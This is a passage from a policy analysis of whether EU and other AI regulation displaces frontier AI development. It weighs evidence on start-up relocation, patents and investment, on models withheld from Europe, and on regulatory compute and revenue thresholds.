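The simplest proposal is to regulate internal use directly. The EU could require a developer with European customers to report on the powerful models it keeps to itself, much as SB 53 does. This would cover most of today's leading companies but not a secretive developer that sold nothing in Europe.

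*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Trager, Harack and colleagues, proposed a more ambitious scheme in which an international body would set minimum safety standards and certify jurisdictions rather than individual companies. To qualify, a government would have to adopt the standards and enforce them on its developers. Certified countries would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips.

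Aviation works in a similar way. A United Nations agency audits each country's aviation regulator, and other countries can restrict flights by airlines from places with poor oversight. Such a system for AI would raise *M*, the cost of escaping a rule, because a developer that moved to an uncertified country would lose its customers in every certified country, not just the one it left.

The proposal has several weaknesses. A customs officer can see where an aircraft comes from but can't easily tell which AI model helped design a machine part. Military AI falls outside the scheme, so a government could move dangerous work into its armed forces. Governments could also use certification as diplomatic leverage. Most importantly, the import ban would have little effect unless the largest economies joined. If the United States or China stayed out, other countries would have to choose between enforcing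 the ban and using many of the best models.

Conditions on chip exports would take effect before anyone trained a model. Because a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, exporting governments could require buyers to secure their data centres, report large training runs and admit inspectors. These conditions would cover models that never go on sale, unlike a law based on market access.

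But smugglers can move chips, and companies already own millions of them. China is also building its own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs for a given result. The United States would have the most influence over such a system, and most of the leading developers are based there. Unless it imposed the same conditions on them, chip rules would not constrain a company that had moved to America to avoid European regulation.

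## Has AI development left the EU since the AI Act?

The EU did very little frontier development before the AI Act, so there was little that could leave. This also makes departures hard to see in the data. If a single laboratory in Paris stopped frontier development, Europe could lose a large part of its frontier work while the world's total barely changed.

### The gap is older than the Act

Around the time the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, companies in the EU attracted about 6 per cent of the world's investment in AI start-ups, compared with 53 per cent for American companies and 23 per cent for Chinese companies, according to figures cited in *AI Act Impact Survey* (Liebl and Klein, 2022). Venture capital overall was also scarcer in the EU, averaging 0.2 per cent of GDP a year over about a decade, compared with 0.7 per cent in the United States, according to NBER's *Privacy Regulation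 and Transatlantic Venture Investment*.

Computing power was just as concentrated. In the dataset of large AI clusters described earlier, the EU and all other countries outside the United States and China together had only about 10 per cent of the total performance in March 2025, five months before the Act's duties on frontier models began.

Start-ups were also leaving. The European Investment Bank's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2026) repeats two figures from a 2024 report on European competitiveness that Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote for the Commission. About 10 per cent of the EU's fast-growing young companies relocate abroad, most of them to the United States. Nearly 30 per cent of Europe's "unicorns", start-ups valued at more than $1 billion, moved their headquarters abroad between 2008 and 2021. The second figure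 stops in the year the Commission proposed the AI Act, though people often quote it in arguments about the Act. It is more useful as a baseline, since some companies would have left after 2021 whatever the EU did.

### Do any of the trends bend?

If the Act drove AI development out of the EU, some measure of European AI activity should start to fall around 2021, when the Commission proposed it, 2024, when it became law, or 2025, when its duties on general-purpose models began.

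The most direct measure is the number of notable models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, using a list kept by the research group Epoch AI, counts 50 from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea and 2 from Europe. One of the European models came from France and the other from Britain, which has no equivalent of the AI Act. The EU produced one of the 95 models on the list, or about 1 per cent.

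Comparing different editions of the Index can be misleading, because Epoch AI keeps adding old models to its list. Stanford HAI warns that totals may not match between editions. The 2024 edition counted 21 notable models from the EU in 2023, and the 2025 edition counted three from all of Europe in 2024. Some of that fall may be real, but some may come from changes to the list. The Next Web (2026) compared editions and reported that China's count had doubled from 15 to 30 in a year and that America's had grown, while the Index, using a single version of the list, found that the number of new models fell in every major region.

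The list is also a hand-picked selection of noteworthy models, and it can miss work that Europeans do for American companies. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, yet Britain has one model on the list.

Investment figures can also mislead, because a region's share can fall even when nothing has left it. Private investment in AI worldwide grew by 127.5 per cent in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, and American investment more than doubled, to $286 billion. A region that doubled its investment that year still lost share. Our World in Data adds that the series leaves out publicly traded companies and that one large deal can produce a spike. A single large deal affects Europe's figures more than America's, because Europe has fewer of them.

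There is better information on research spending, though it covers every industry and not just AI. Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, give average spending on research and development as a share of GDP for several periods. Three of them follow one another without overlapping:

| Period | EU | United States | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–17 | 1.98% | 2.78% | 0.80 |
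| 2018–20 | 2.13% | 3.21% | 1.08 |
| 2021–23 | 2.22% | 3.55% | 1.33 |

The gap between American and European spending grew by 0.28 points before the AI Act was proposed in 2021 and by 0.25 points afterward, so the proposal made no visible difference. Tomić and Dragičević's figures put the gap at 0.82 points in 2005 and still about 0.80 a decade later. Nearly all of the widening came after 2017, which doesn't quite fit their description of a gradual widening since 2005. The widening began too early for the AI Act to have started it. European spending rose over this period, but American spending rose faster.

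AI researchers do not appear to be moving to the United States in large numbers either. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has dropped by 89 per cent since 2017. That figure covers people from all countries, and American immigration policy may explain much of the drop. Still, if the Act did prompt many Europeans to move to the United States, they did so while total arrivals were falling steeply.

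### AI patents grew faster in the EU than in America

The favourite statistic of the Act's supporters also comes from Tomić and Dragičević. They counted applications to the European Patent Office in core AI, meaning neural networks, machine learning and systems that reason from stored knowledge. Applications from the EU were 97.9 per cent higher in 2021 than their average for 2016 to 2020, compared with 78.6 per cent for the United States and 102.3 per cent for the rest of the world. The EU's increase was still larger than the American one when they counted only patents with applicants or inventors in several countries, a rough sign of quality.

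These numbers show that European AI patent applications were growing faster than American ones, but not whether growth sped up or slowed down in 2021, when the Commission published its proposal. If applications had grown by a steady 28 per cent a year throughout, the 2021 total would have been 97.5 per cent above the average of the previous five years, almost exactly the EU's figure. Steady growth of 23 per cent a year would give roughly the American figure.

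The study also has only one year of data after the proposal. Inventors must have done much of the research behind the 2021 applications before the proposal came out that April. No duty under the Act applied until 2025, and the 2021 draft had no rules for general-purpose models, so even a perfect test of the proposal's effect would not measure the effect of the rules that frontier developers now face.

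Tomić and Dragičević used a stricter method, synthetic control. They built an artificial EU that was half the United States and half a mix of Britain, South Korea and Switzerland, weighted so that its share of core AI patents followed the real EU's before 2021. In 2021 the real EU's share was 3.8 percentage points higher than the artificial one's. To check whether this gap was unusual, they repeated the exercise for each of the eleven countries in the pool, as though it had proposed the law. The EU's result ranked seventh out of twelve, which gives a p-value of 0.58. Gaps of that size also appeared in countries that had not proposed the law, so the test found no sign of harm or benefit.

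People have cited another of their results for more than it supports. They estimate that regulation explains 1.7 per cent of the gap in research spending between the EU and the United States, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.0 to 9.7 per cent. But they measured regulation with an OECD index of general barriers to competition, such as licensing rules and state control of companies. The index doesn't cover AI rules, and the data stop in 2023. The shares they assign to the six possible causes also add up to about 155 per cent, because the causes overlap. The largest, at 51 per cent, is the fragmentation of Europe's capital markets, which results partly from different financial rules in each country. The estimate is some evidence against blaming Europe's lag on regulation in general, but it doesn't measure the effect of the AI Act.

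Tomić and Dragičević's claim that AI talent flows from the United States to the EU is weaker still. In 2022, about 98 AI patents had American inventors and an EU owner, while about 77 had EU inventors and an American owner. (These are fractional counts, since many patents have inventors in several countries.) But those American inventors live in the United States. A German company that opened a laboratory in California would add to the first number, even though it would be placing research outside the EU, which is what critics of the Act worry about. The second number also more than doubled between 2018 and 2022, while the first rose by about a fifth.

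Patents are a poor measure of frontier work. Companies that train large language models usually keep their best methods secret or publish them rather than patent them, and an AI patent is as likely to cover a medical scanner or a factory robot as a language model.

### How investors reacted to the proposal

Investors can respond to a law years before it applies, so share prices can be used to measure their expectations. An event study takes the change in a company's share price around a piece of news and subtracts the change expected from the movement of the rest of the market. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an IMF working paper, did this for the days around the AI Act's proposal in April 2021.

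Companies with a larger EU presence that were also hiring AI staff faster earned higher returns than others. The effect was stronger for companies working on high-risk AI and for those with compliance experience. The paper attributes the higher returns to knowledge of how to work under EU rules, a valuable asset it calls jurisdictional capital. It also found that these companies increased the EU's share of their revenue when their competitors had a smaller presence there.

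That result is hard to reconcile with a general expectation that the Act would drive AI business out of Europe. But it compares companies with one another, so it would look the same if the proposal hurt all of them and hurt the experienced ones least. Investors may also have marked up established companies because they expected the law to keep newcomers out, which is one of the critics' complaints. And event studies need listed companies, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral were all private or did not yet exist when the Act was proposed.

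### What start-ups planned and what they did

In October and November 2022, while the EU was still negotiating the Act, Liebl and Klein surveyed 113 AI start-ups in six member states. Half expected the Act to slow their AI work. According to the summary, 16 per cent were considering either giving up AI or relocating outside the EU, but later in the same document the figure is around 12 per cent.

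The two percentages may describe the same answers. Companies could tick more than one box, and the 113 companies gave 142 answers, so 18 answers would be 16 per cent of the companies and just under 13 per cent of the answers. Either way, the figure combines stopping and moving, which matter very differently for displacement because a start-up that closes does not move any development elsewhere.

Respondents had reason to sound alarmed because they were commenting on a draft that legislators could still change, and the AI associations that published the survey were campaigning to change it. A third of the start-ups had not looked at the Act before the survey. The questionnaire also had some odd wording, such as a "neutral impact" option which stated that the costs of compliance outweighed the benefits.

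The European Investment Bank later studied companies that had moved. With the consultancy EY, it contacted 440 firms in digital technology, biotechnology and clean technology, most of which had European origins and headquarters elsewhere. It completed 91 interviews and used 71 of them. Of those 71 companies, 55 had gone to the United States and 13 to Britain.

All of them kept their engineers and researchers, and so their development work, in the EU. A typical company moved its legal seat by creating a parent company in Delaware and making the European business its subsidiary. It also moved part of its sales work to a team hired in America. Some of the American parents were little more than shells, set up so that investors and clients would see an American firm.

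The bank groups the founders' reasons under five headings, beginning with the ones they stressed most:

1. **Markets.** America offers one large market with one main language, and its corporate customers are quicker to try new technology.
2. **Finance.** American investors write larger cheques and often want a company to have its legal seat in America. In 11 cases, investors had explicitly asked for the move.
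3. **Regulation.** Founders complained about rules that differ between member states, the AI Act, GDPR, monthly tax filings in Germany and compulsory visits to a notary.
4. **Culture.** They found Americans more tolerant of risk and failure.
5. **Talent.** They wanted experienced sales staff and easier hiring and firing, though they were happy with European engineers.

Regulation comes third, but the categories overlap. Europe's market is fragmented partly because rules differ between countries, and American investors like Delaware companies partly because they know Delaware law. But the AI Act was only one of many complaints, and these moves took place between 2010 and 2024, so most of them cannot have been a response to it.

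The interviews can't be used to estimate how many companies left, because the bank sought out companies that had. It warns that the sample is not representative. The interviews also don't show how many of the start-ups that talked about leaving in 2022 did so, because the two studies covered different firms and many of the bank's interviewees don't make AI.

*Europe's AI overregulation* (Erixon, 2026) gives a much more dramatic account. By March 2026, Fredrik Erixon, who runs the Brussels think tank ECIPE, had counted 74 European AI companies that had left because of overregulation since the Act's adoption in spring 2024. Someone from the German technology industry then asked around his own network and found 136 start-ups that had left within 18 months because of the Act. Unlike the bank's interviewees, Erixon writes, these companies took everything with them.

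Neither list is public, so nobody can check which companies are on them, how large they were or why they left. Even if the numbers are right, they still need a comparison. Liebl and Klein cite an estimate of 1,600 AI start-ups in Europe, including Britain, in 2019. The figure of 136 is 8.5 per cent of that total, and the number of AI start-ups has surely grown since. Some of those companies would have left anyway. A list of names with dates and reasons would be the best evidence yet for the critics' side, but unfortunately Erixon hasn't published one.

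### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Siemens

Mistral, the EU's best-known developer of large models, started in Paris in 2023, two years after the Commission proposed the AI Act. In September 2025, a month after the Act's duties on general-purpose models began, it raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML led the round. Mistral has signed the Code of Practice.

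The Act did not stop Mistral, a new company, from entering the field in Europe or finding capital there. It could still have made Mistral smaller than it would otherwise have been, and the founders evidently thought it might. Vestbee, a website for the start-up industry, lists the company among those warning that the law could hurt competitiveness and push talent abroad.

Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, was once Germany's main hope for a frontier developer. In 2024, just after the AI Act became law, it stopped competing to build the largest models and turned to helping companies and governments use AI. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said that having a European language model was not enough of a business to justify the investment, though the timing fits the critics' argument. No foreign developer took over the project. American companies were already building larger models with far more money, and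 they continued to do so.

Siemens is the clearest case of a large company blaming regulation for an investment decision. Erixon quotes a Bloomberg interview from April 2026 in which its chief executive, Roland Busch, said that much of a €1 billion investment in industrial AI would go to the United States because of Europe's regulatory burden. His statement deserves more weight than a survey answer because he was describing his company's plans. But he made it while the EU was rewriting the Act, so it was also lobbying. Siemens had other reasons to spend in America, where it had bought the software company Altair for about $10 billion the year before. Its industrial AI also runs factories and machines, so if the money moves, Europe loses investment but no frontier model development shifts to another developer.

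### The case that the Act did harm

Critics can grant nearly all of this and still argue that the Act has damaged European AI.

Their best argument is that counts of departures miss companies that never relocate because their founders, expecting trouble at home, incorporate in Delaware from the start. The European Investment Bank found enough of these firms to give them their own category, and found that their founders had the same motives as those who moved later. In 2022, nearly two years before the Act became law, one investor told Liebl and Klein that his fund had moved its first significant high-risk AI start-up to the United States purely because of the regulation it expected.

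Uncertainty can do damage even if the final duties are mild. The Commission had assumed that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems would count as high-risk. In the survey, a third of the start-ups classed their own product as high-risk, and the share rose to about half when those that might be high-risk were included. Many may have been wrong, but a start-up that wrongly expects a bill of €200,000 or more and tells its investors can still lose its funding. The EU then postponed the high-risk duties shortly before they were due. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) argues that announcing strict rules and then delaying them damages the EU's credibility without giving it the scale or capital it lacks.

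The burden also falls more heavily on small companies, because a fixed cost that a company with a legal department can absorb would put a firm of four people out of business. Draghi's report named regulation as one of the main causes of Europe's weak competitiveness. He objected more to the accumulation of rules than to any single law, and he asked the Commission to assess how its laws affect small companies. ICLE, an American think tank that favours light regulation, argues that the Commission gave start-ups uneven attention when it designed its digital laws.

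Europe can lose something even when companies stay. Semafor's *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* describes a survey in which a third of European developers at small technology companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, while 60 per cent had not.

This is a respectable case that Europe has lost some start-ups and investment because of the Act, or the expectation of it, but a much weaker case about frontier models. The complaints are mostly about the high-risk duties, which have not yet started to apply. In a speech in September 2025, Draghi called for a pause in the high-risk rules but thought that the Act's first rules had taken effect without major complications. The heavier duties on the most capable models apply to hardly any developers based in the EU.

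A medical start-up that moves from Munich to Boston is a loss to Munich. It doesn't hand frontier development to anyone.

### What would settle it

Comparing the number of new AI start-ups in the EU and the United States before and after April 2021 is a weak test of the Act's effect. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off a boom centred on California, so the EU would probably have fallen behind after 2021 even without the Act. Company databases also take years to add young companies, and may take longer for European ones. As with the venture-capital studies of GDPR, a wider gap would not show whether the missing companies had moved or had never been founded.

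Comparisons within the EU would be more convincing. The postponement of the high-risk duties makes one possible, because it delayed an expected burden for some start-ups but not others. If those duties were deterring investors, investment in recruitment and medical AI should recover relative to investment in low-risk AI in the same countries, then fall again as December 2027 approaches. The test would be imperfect, since news of the delay came out gradually and investors may expect another delay.

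Researchers could look for an effect on frontier models around the threshold of 10^25 operations. European developers might keep their models just below it or cancel larger ones, while similar developers with no European customers exceed it. There are so few European developers that researchers would have to examine them one at a time. Researchers could also count the EU's models by year in a single version of Epoch AI's list to check whether the apparent collapse after 2023 is real.

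Two other steps would cost little. Someone could contact the 113 start-ups from 2022 again and find out how many of those that considered leaving are still in Europe. The EU could also build the database of company relocations that the European Investment Bank recommends. It would need to include companies that Europeans founded abroad from the start, and to record where the engineers work as well as where the company is incorporated.

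## Which AI models have been withheld from Europe, and why?

Europeans sometimes get a new AI model weeks after Americans do, and occasionally don't get it at all. These cases are easier to count than start-ups that left Europe or were never founded, because launch dates in each market are public.

### Counting late releases

The best count comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. It covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11 per cent reached the EU later than the US or not at all, and the figure for the UK was 7 per cent.

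The researchers then used public sources to judge the most likely main cause of each delay or non-release. They counted 68 cases. That total seems to include some models twice, once for each market, because 11 per cent of 375 is about 41 cases in the EU and 7 per cent is about 26 in Britain. They tentatively named regulation as the main cause of 56 cases, though not always the only one. Another nine had causes such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product, and the remaining three fall into neither group. Even if regulation caused every British case, it must also have caused about 30 in the EU. By this count, it delayed or blocked between 8 and 11 per cent of EU releases.

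The release dates are more reliable than the explanations for delays. Public explanations often come from the companies, which would rather blame a regulator than admit that a product wasn't ready. GovAI's technical reports also don't go through formal peer review. And the method can't detect a delay that affects every market. If a company held a model back worldwide while it met a European requirement, the American and European release dates would match.

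Counting releases also gives a minor model as much weight as a flagship. The researchers therefore checked access to whichever model ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Britain never waited for the top model, and the EU waited only once, for 71 days, when Anthropic launched the web app for Claude 3 Opus in 2024. European software developers could still use that model through Anthropic's programming interface from the first day.

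Meta withheld or delayed about 26 per cent of its releases in the EU and 15 per cent in the UK, far more than the other three companies. The average for all four in the EU was 11 per cent. One likely reason is that Meta wanted to train on its users' posts and photographs. The study found that data protection was the main regulatory barrier, especially for training on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seemed to face more difficulty than text models.

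Britain kept the GDPR's main rules after it left the EU, so the text of that law can't explain the difference between 11 and 7 per cent. The researchers attribute the difference to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on how the rules apply to language models. If they are right, European regulators could shorten some delays by answering companies' questions sooner, without weakening privacy. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, said policymakers should consider delayed access whenever they design or apply AI rules (quoted in Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*).

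The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. But the Act's duties on general-purpose models applied for only the last ten of the study's 96 months, and the Commission couldn't enforce them then. Delays and non-releases generally became less common over the eight years, and the researchers found none among publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. These findings are mildly reassuring about the duties themselves, but they can't show how companies behave when they face fines.

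### Meta's licence for Llama

In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, though it still intended to release them in Britain. It blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. Its complaint was about GDPR, not the AI Act. A month earlier, at the request of Ireland's data-protection regulator, Meta had paused a plan to train on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts.

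When Llama 3.2 came out that September, Meta did not license the multimodal versions to people living in the EU or to companies with their main place of business there. Europeans could still use the text-only versions. Meta repeated the exclusion for Llama 4 in April 2025, and because every Llama 4 model was multimodal, the exclusion covered the whole family.

The terms made an exception for people using a finished product that contained one of the models. An American company could build an app on Llama 3.2 and sell it in France, while a French company had no right to build the same app. The terms also did little to stop anyone willing to ignore them, since people can copy open weights freely. The exclusion mostly hurt law-abiding European developers, along with any European researchers who wanted to test the models for safety.

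Meta began training on Europeans' public posts in May 2025, after regulators clarified what GDPR allowed. This fits GovAI's suggestion that delays fell partly because companies became more certain about the rules.

### Siri on the Mac but not on the iPhone

Apple launched Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its voice assistant, in September 2026. iDNES.cz's *Chytřejší Siri s AI se v Evropě zatím odkládá* reports that Apple made it available in the EU on Macs and Vision Pro headsets but withheld it from iPhones, iPads and Apple Watches. ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri* adds that British users are unaffected, while users in China must wait until Apple has dealt with regulatory requirements there.

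Apple blames the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU competition law that makes the largest technology platforms open up to rivals. Apple says European regulators read the law as requiring it to give other companies' AI systems almost unlimited access to a user's device. Those systems could read and send messages or make purchases without constant supervision. Apple says this would be unsafe and that it needs time to build protections. The Commission told Reuters that the decision not to launch was Apple's alone.

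The difference between the Mac and the iPhone supports Apple's account that the DMA is the law involved. GDPR and the AI Act apply to an assistant on either device, but the DMA's duties cover only the operating systems of the iPhone and iPad, not the Mac's, and the watch needs a paired iPhone. The AI Act is therefore unlikely to explain this delay.

Apple may also be using the delay as a bargaining tool. SMARTmania's *Těšíte se na Siri AI?* reports that the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman thinks Apple hopes frustrated customers will put pressure on the Commission. He called a wait of about five months the best possible outcome. Apple could also sincerely worry about security, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each motive matters. Either way, the dispute is over a competition rule, and Apple has raised safety as an argument against it.

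### Mythos and the American restrictions

Anthropic did not put Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, on general sale anywhere, so ordinary software companies in the United States had no more access than those in Europe. In April 2026 it gave the model to over forty organisations, including Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. They could use it only for defence, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*.

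European authorities had no access to Anthropic's restricted model at first. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access, while Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested the model. OpenAI, by contrast, had offered the Commission access to its own restricted model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, without being asked.

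In late May, Anthropic proposed giving ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos, and the two sides spent months negotiating the terms. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the White House complicated the talks by restricting foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, another powerful Anthropic model. The White House later eased those limits. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released to selected partners about three months earlier. ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1.

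The GovAI researchers describe the American measures as export controls and say they led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and also Fable, which had been widely available. They suggest that American national security policy may now limit European access more than European regulation does. In 2026 an American rule ended Europeans' access to a frontier model they already had, though one episode is weak evidence of a trend.

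Restricting a model delays access to its capabilities only until someone else releases an equivalent. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, makes this point about Mythos, noting that the best closed model leads the best open one by just 3.3 per cent on the Arena leaderboard. But Arena ranks models by which answers people prefer, so it's a poor guide to how soon an open model could match Mythos at breaking into computers.

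### Launches since August 2026

Since the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, the most visible delays have involved consumer assistants that can act on a user's behalf. In October, Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026) listed Siri, Meta's Muse assistant and OpenAI's dots as products that Americans had and most EU residents didn't. *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) adds Anthropic's Claude Duet, another always-on assistant.

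| Product | First launch in 2026 | Availability in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Muse assistant (Meta) | 8 September | Not available to consumers by 3 December |
| Siri AI (Apple) | 14 September | At launch, only on Mac and Vision Pro |
| Dots (OpenAI) | Late September | Available since 2 December |
| Claude Duet (Anthropic) | 21 October, as a research preview | Not available to consumers by 3 December |

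Dots arrived in Europe after about nine weeks. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) reports that the same expansion brought them to Britain and Switzerland, where neither the AI Act nor the DMA applies. If those laws alone had caused the wait, OpenAI could have launched in those two countries earlier. Both have data-protection laws similar to the EU's, so privacy law is a more likely obstacle. OpenAI may also treat Europe as one region when it plans a launch.

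The reasons for the other two delays are harder to establish. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank, told Marketplace that the EU's strict technology laws explain the delays in general. That explanation covers data protection and competition law as well as the AI Act. The dates for Muse and Claude Duet come from Faisal's article on Paktechstan, a small technology site, so they deserve some caution.

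All four products are applications built on AI models. A company can hold back an agent that reads email and spends money while still offering the underlying model in the EU, so these delays are poor evidence about the effect of the Act's duties on frontier models. A proper test would extend GovAI's list of model releases beyond May 2026.

### Why a late release is not displaced development

In each of these cases the company had already built the product. Meta trained Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 and released them elsewhere, and Apple finished Siri AI. No other developer took over the work. In the earlier formula, D is the development that a rule removes from the companies it covers. Here D was zero, so there was no development to leak. GovAI's 11 per cent is a share of launches, not of development lost or moved.

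For the same reason, withholding a model from Europe does little to reduce the dangers of building it. It may protect Europeans from some kinds of misuse at home, but a hacker elsewhere can still use the model to attack a European hospital.

Late releases could still contribute to displacement eventually if they cost companies enough money. Suppose a company earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, spread evenly across its models. If 11 per cent of the models arrive there 71 days late, and customers spend nothing on them in the meantime, the company loses 0.2 × 0.11 × 71 ÷ 365, or about 0.4 per cent of a year's revenue. If those models never arrive there, it loses 2.2 per cent. At Meta's rate of 26 per cent, it would lose 5.2 per cent.

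Actual losses are probably smaller, because many customers would keep paying for an older model. Apple still sells iPhones in Europe at roughly the usual price without Siri AI. Llama was free to most users, so excluding Europeans cost Meta little direct income. A loss of 5 per cent might change what a company trains next, but a loss of half a per cent is unlikely to.

Customers who can't get one model may also choose another. A French developer without rights to Llama 3.2 could use an image-reading model from Mistral in Paris or from Alibaba in Hangzhou. Only the switch to Alibaba comes close to pushing development to a less careful developer, and only if Alibaba is less careful than Meta and the extra users help it build more. An iPhone owner without Siri AI can install ChatGPT, whose maker has the same EU duties as any other large provider. Some users will turn to open-weight models, which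 raise separate problems.

The effect on regulators may matter more for safety. The AI Office has little power over a model that stays out of the EU, so it may know least about the models with the most dangerous abilities. ENISA got access to Mythos 5 five weeks after the Commission's new powers began, but the Commission credited "constructive engagement" rather than a legal demand. The threat of those powers may have helped, although OpenAI had made its offer months before they existed. *UE obține acces la Mythos 5* (Sfrijan, 2026) reports that ENISA had also received OpenAI's most advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra.

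Lighter regulation would not necessarily have given European authorities access to Mythos 5.1. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, and its institute was among the first outside the United States to test the original Mythos. But Anthropic didn't give the institute Mythos 5.1 either, according to a person familiar with the matter whom Business Standard cites.

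## Do rules hand the lead to less careful companies?

A company's closest rivals are usually in the same market, so if it holds back a model or stops a training run, it can lose the lead without any developer moving abroad. A safety rule could cause this in three ways. Its costs could burden small companies more than large ones. It could have a threshold that leaves some developers uncovered. Or it could be voluntary and so bind only the companies that join.

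### Fixed costs favour the leaders

A start-up needs about as many lawyers to write a safety framework as a company with a hundred times its revenue. Suppose that documents, audits and staff to deal with regulators cost $10 million a year. A company earning $20 billion would spend 0.05 per cent of its revenue on them, and one earning $50 million would spend 20 per cent. The smaller company may give up on building a frontier model or sell itself to a larger one, while the company earning $20 billion carries on as before.

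Anthropic often hears this objection because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, keeps asking for regulation. In June 2026 he called for mandatory testing of models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios expected critics to accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, made much the same accusation in November. He argued that rules aimed only at laboratories with large legal teams let those laboratories write the rules and shut everyone else out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

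If a rule's fixed costs keep newcomers out, that may be a good reason to oppose it, but it also keeps the current leaders ahead, and they currently have the best safety grades. A critic can't easily argue both that frontier rules entrench Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and that they hand the lead to a less careful company.

The two complaints are more compatible over a longer period. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly out of concern about safety. A heavy fixed cost that year might have kept out the company that now has the highest grade. A leader with no serious challengers might also become less careful, since it would have less to fear from a rival with a better reputation. These worries are reasonable for a costly licensing system but less persuasive for the existing laws, whose paperwork probably costs little compared with a frontier training run.

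### Who falls below the thresholds?

Legislators usually deal with fixed costs by exempting small developers. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked them to exempt smaller companies that aren't working at the frontier. But an exemption wide enough to protect every newcomer may also cover a developer building a powerful model.

| Rule | Threshold | Duties below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
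| AI Act, general-purpose models | About 10^23 operations, an indicative figure in the Commission's guidelines | None as a model provider |
| AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 operations | Documentation, copyright policy and summary of training content |
| SB 53, frontier developers | More than 10^26 operations | None |
| SB 53, large frontier developers | More than 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Basic transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protection, but no published safety framework |

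New York's legislators originally wrote the RAISE Act to cover developers with training costs of more than $100 million, then switched to a $500 million revenue test like California's.

Some well-known developers have trained models below these thresholds. The usual estimate of training computation is six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text). For DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, this gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about a thirtieth of California's. Epoch AI estimated that Mistral Large 2, also from 2024, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold but a fifth of California's. DeepSeek and Mistral have both released newer models, and outsiders often can't tell how much computation a recent model used.

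The revenue test also leaves out well-funded companies with little revenue. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised about $3 billion in its first year without selling a product. Such a company could afford a training run above 10^26 operations and still not have to publish a safety framework in California. It might be very careful, but outsiders would have little way of checking. Google or Meta couldn't avoid the requirement by moving its researchers to a small subsidiary, because SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue.

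Dean Ball, a policy researcher, points out that the frontier keeps moving, so a fixed computing threshold that covers only the leaders today will later cover smaller firms that may struggle to comply (Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*). GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations and cost about $40 million to train. At that price, 10^26 operations would cost about $200 million. If the price of computing fell by 30 per cent a year, the same run would cost less than $70 million after three years.

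Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let a developer reach a given capability while staying under the threshold. Ball estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves by around 400 per cent a year, so each operation would achieve five times as much as it did a year earlier. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need 2 × 10^25 next year and 4 × 10^24 the year after. A developer copying it would be below California's threshold after one year and below the EU's after two. Ball adds that many thresholds would not have covered the early reasoning models, which owed much of their ability to extra training after the main run.

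A developer that cheaply copies last year's best model may be dangerous, since criminals can use the copy, but it hasn't taken the lead. To lead without being covered by the rules, a developer would have to either beat the largest companies with a fraction of their computing power or build the world's best model while keeping its revenue below $500 million. Keeping revenue that low would be hard to do for long if it sold the model.

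Companies are also unlikely to stay small to avoid the rules. One whose revenue grew from $490 million to $600 million would gain $110 million in sales, far more than a safety framework is likely to cost.

Ball would rather regulate companies than models, so that rules cover everything a frontier company builds, including models it uses only internally. SB 53 partly does this with its revenue test, but the test applies only to companies that have trained a large enough model.

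### Voluntary schemes and the companies that stay out

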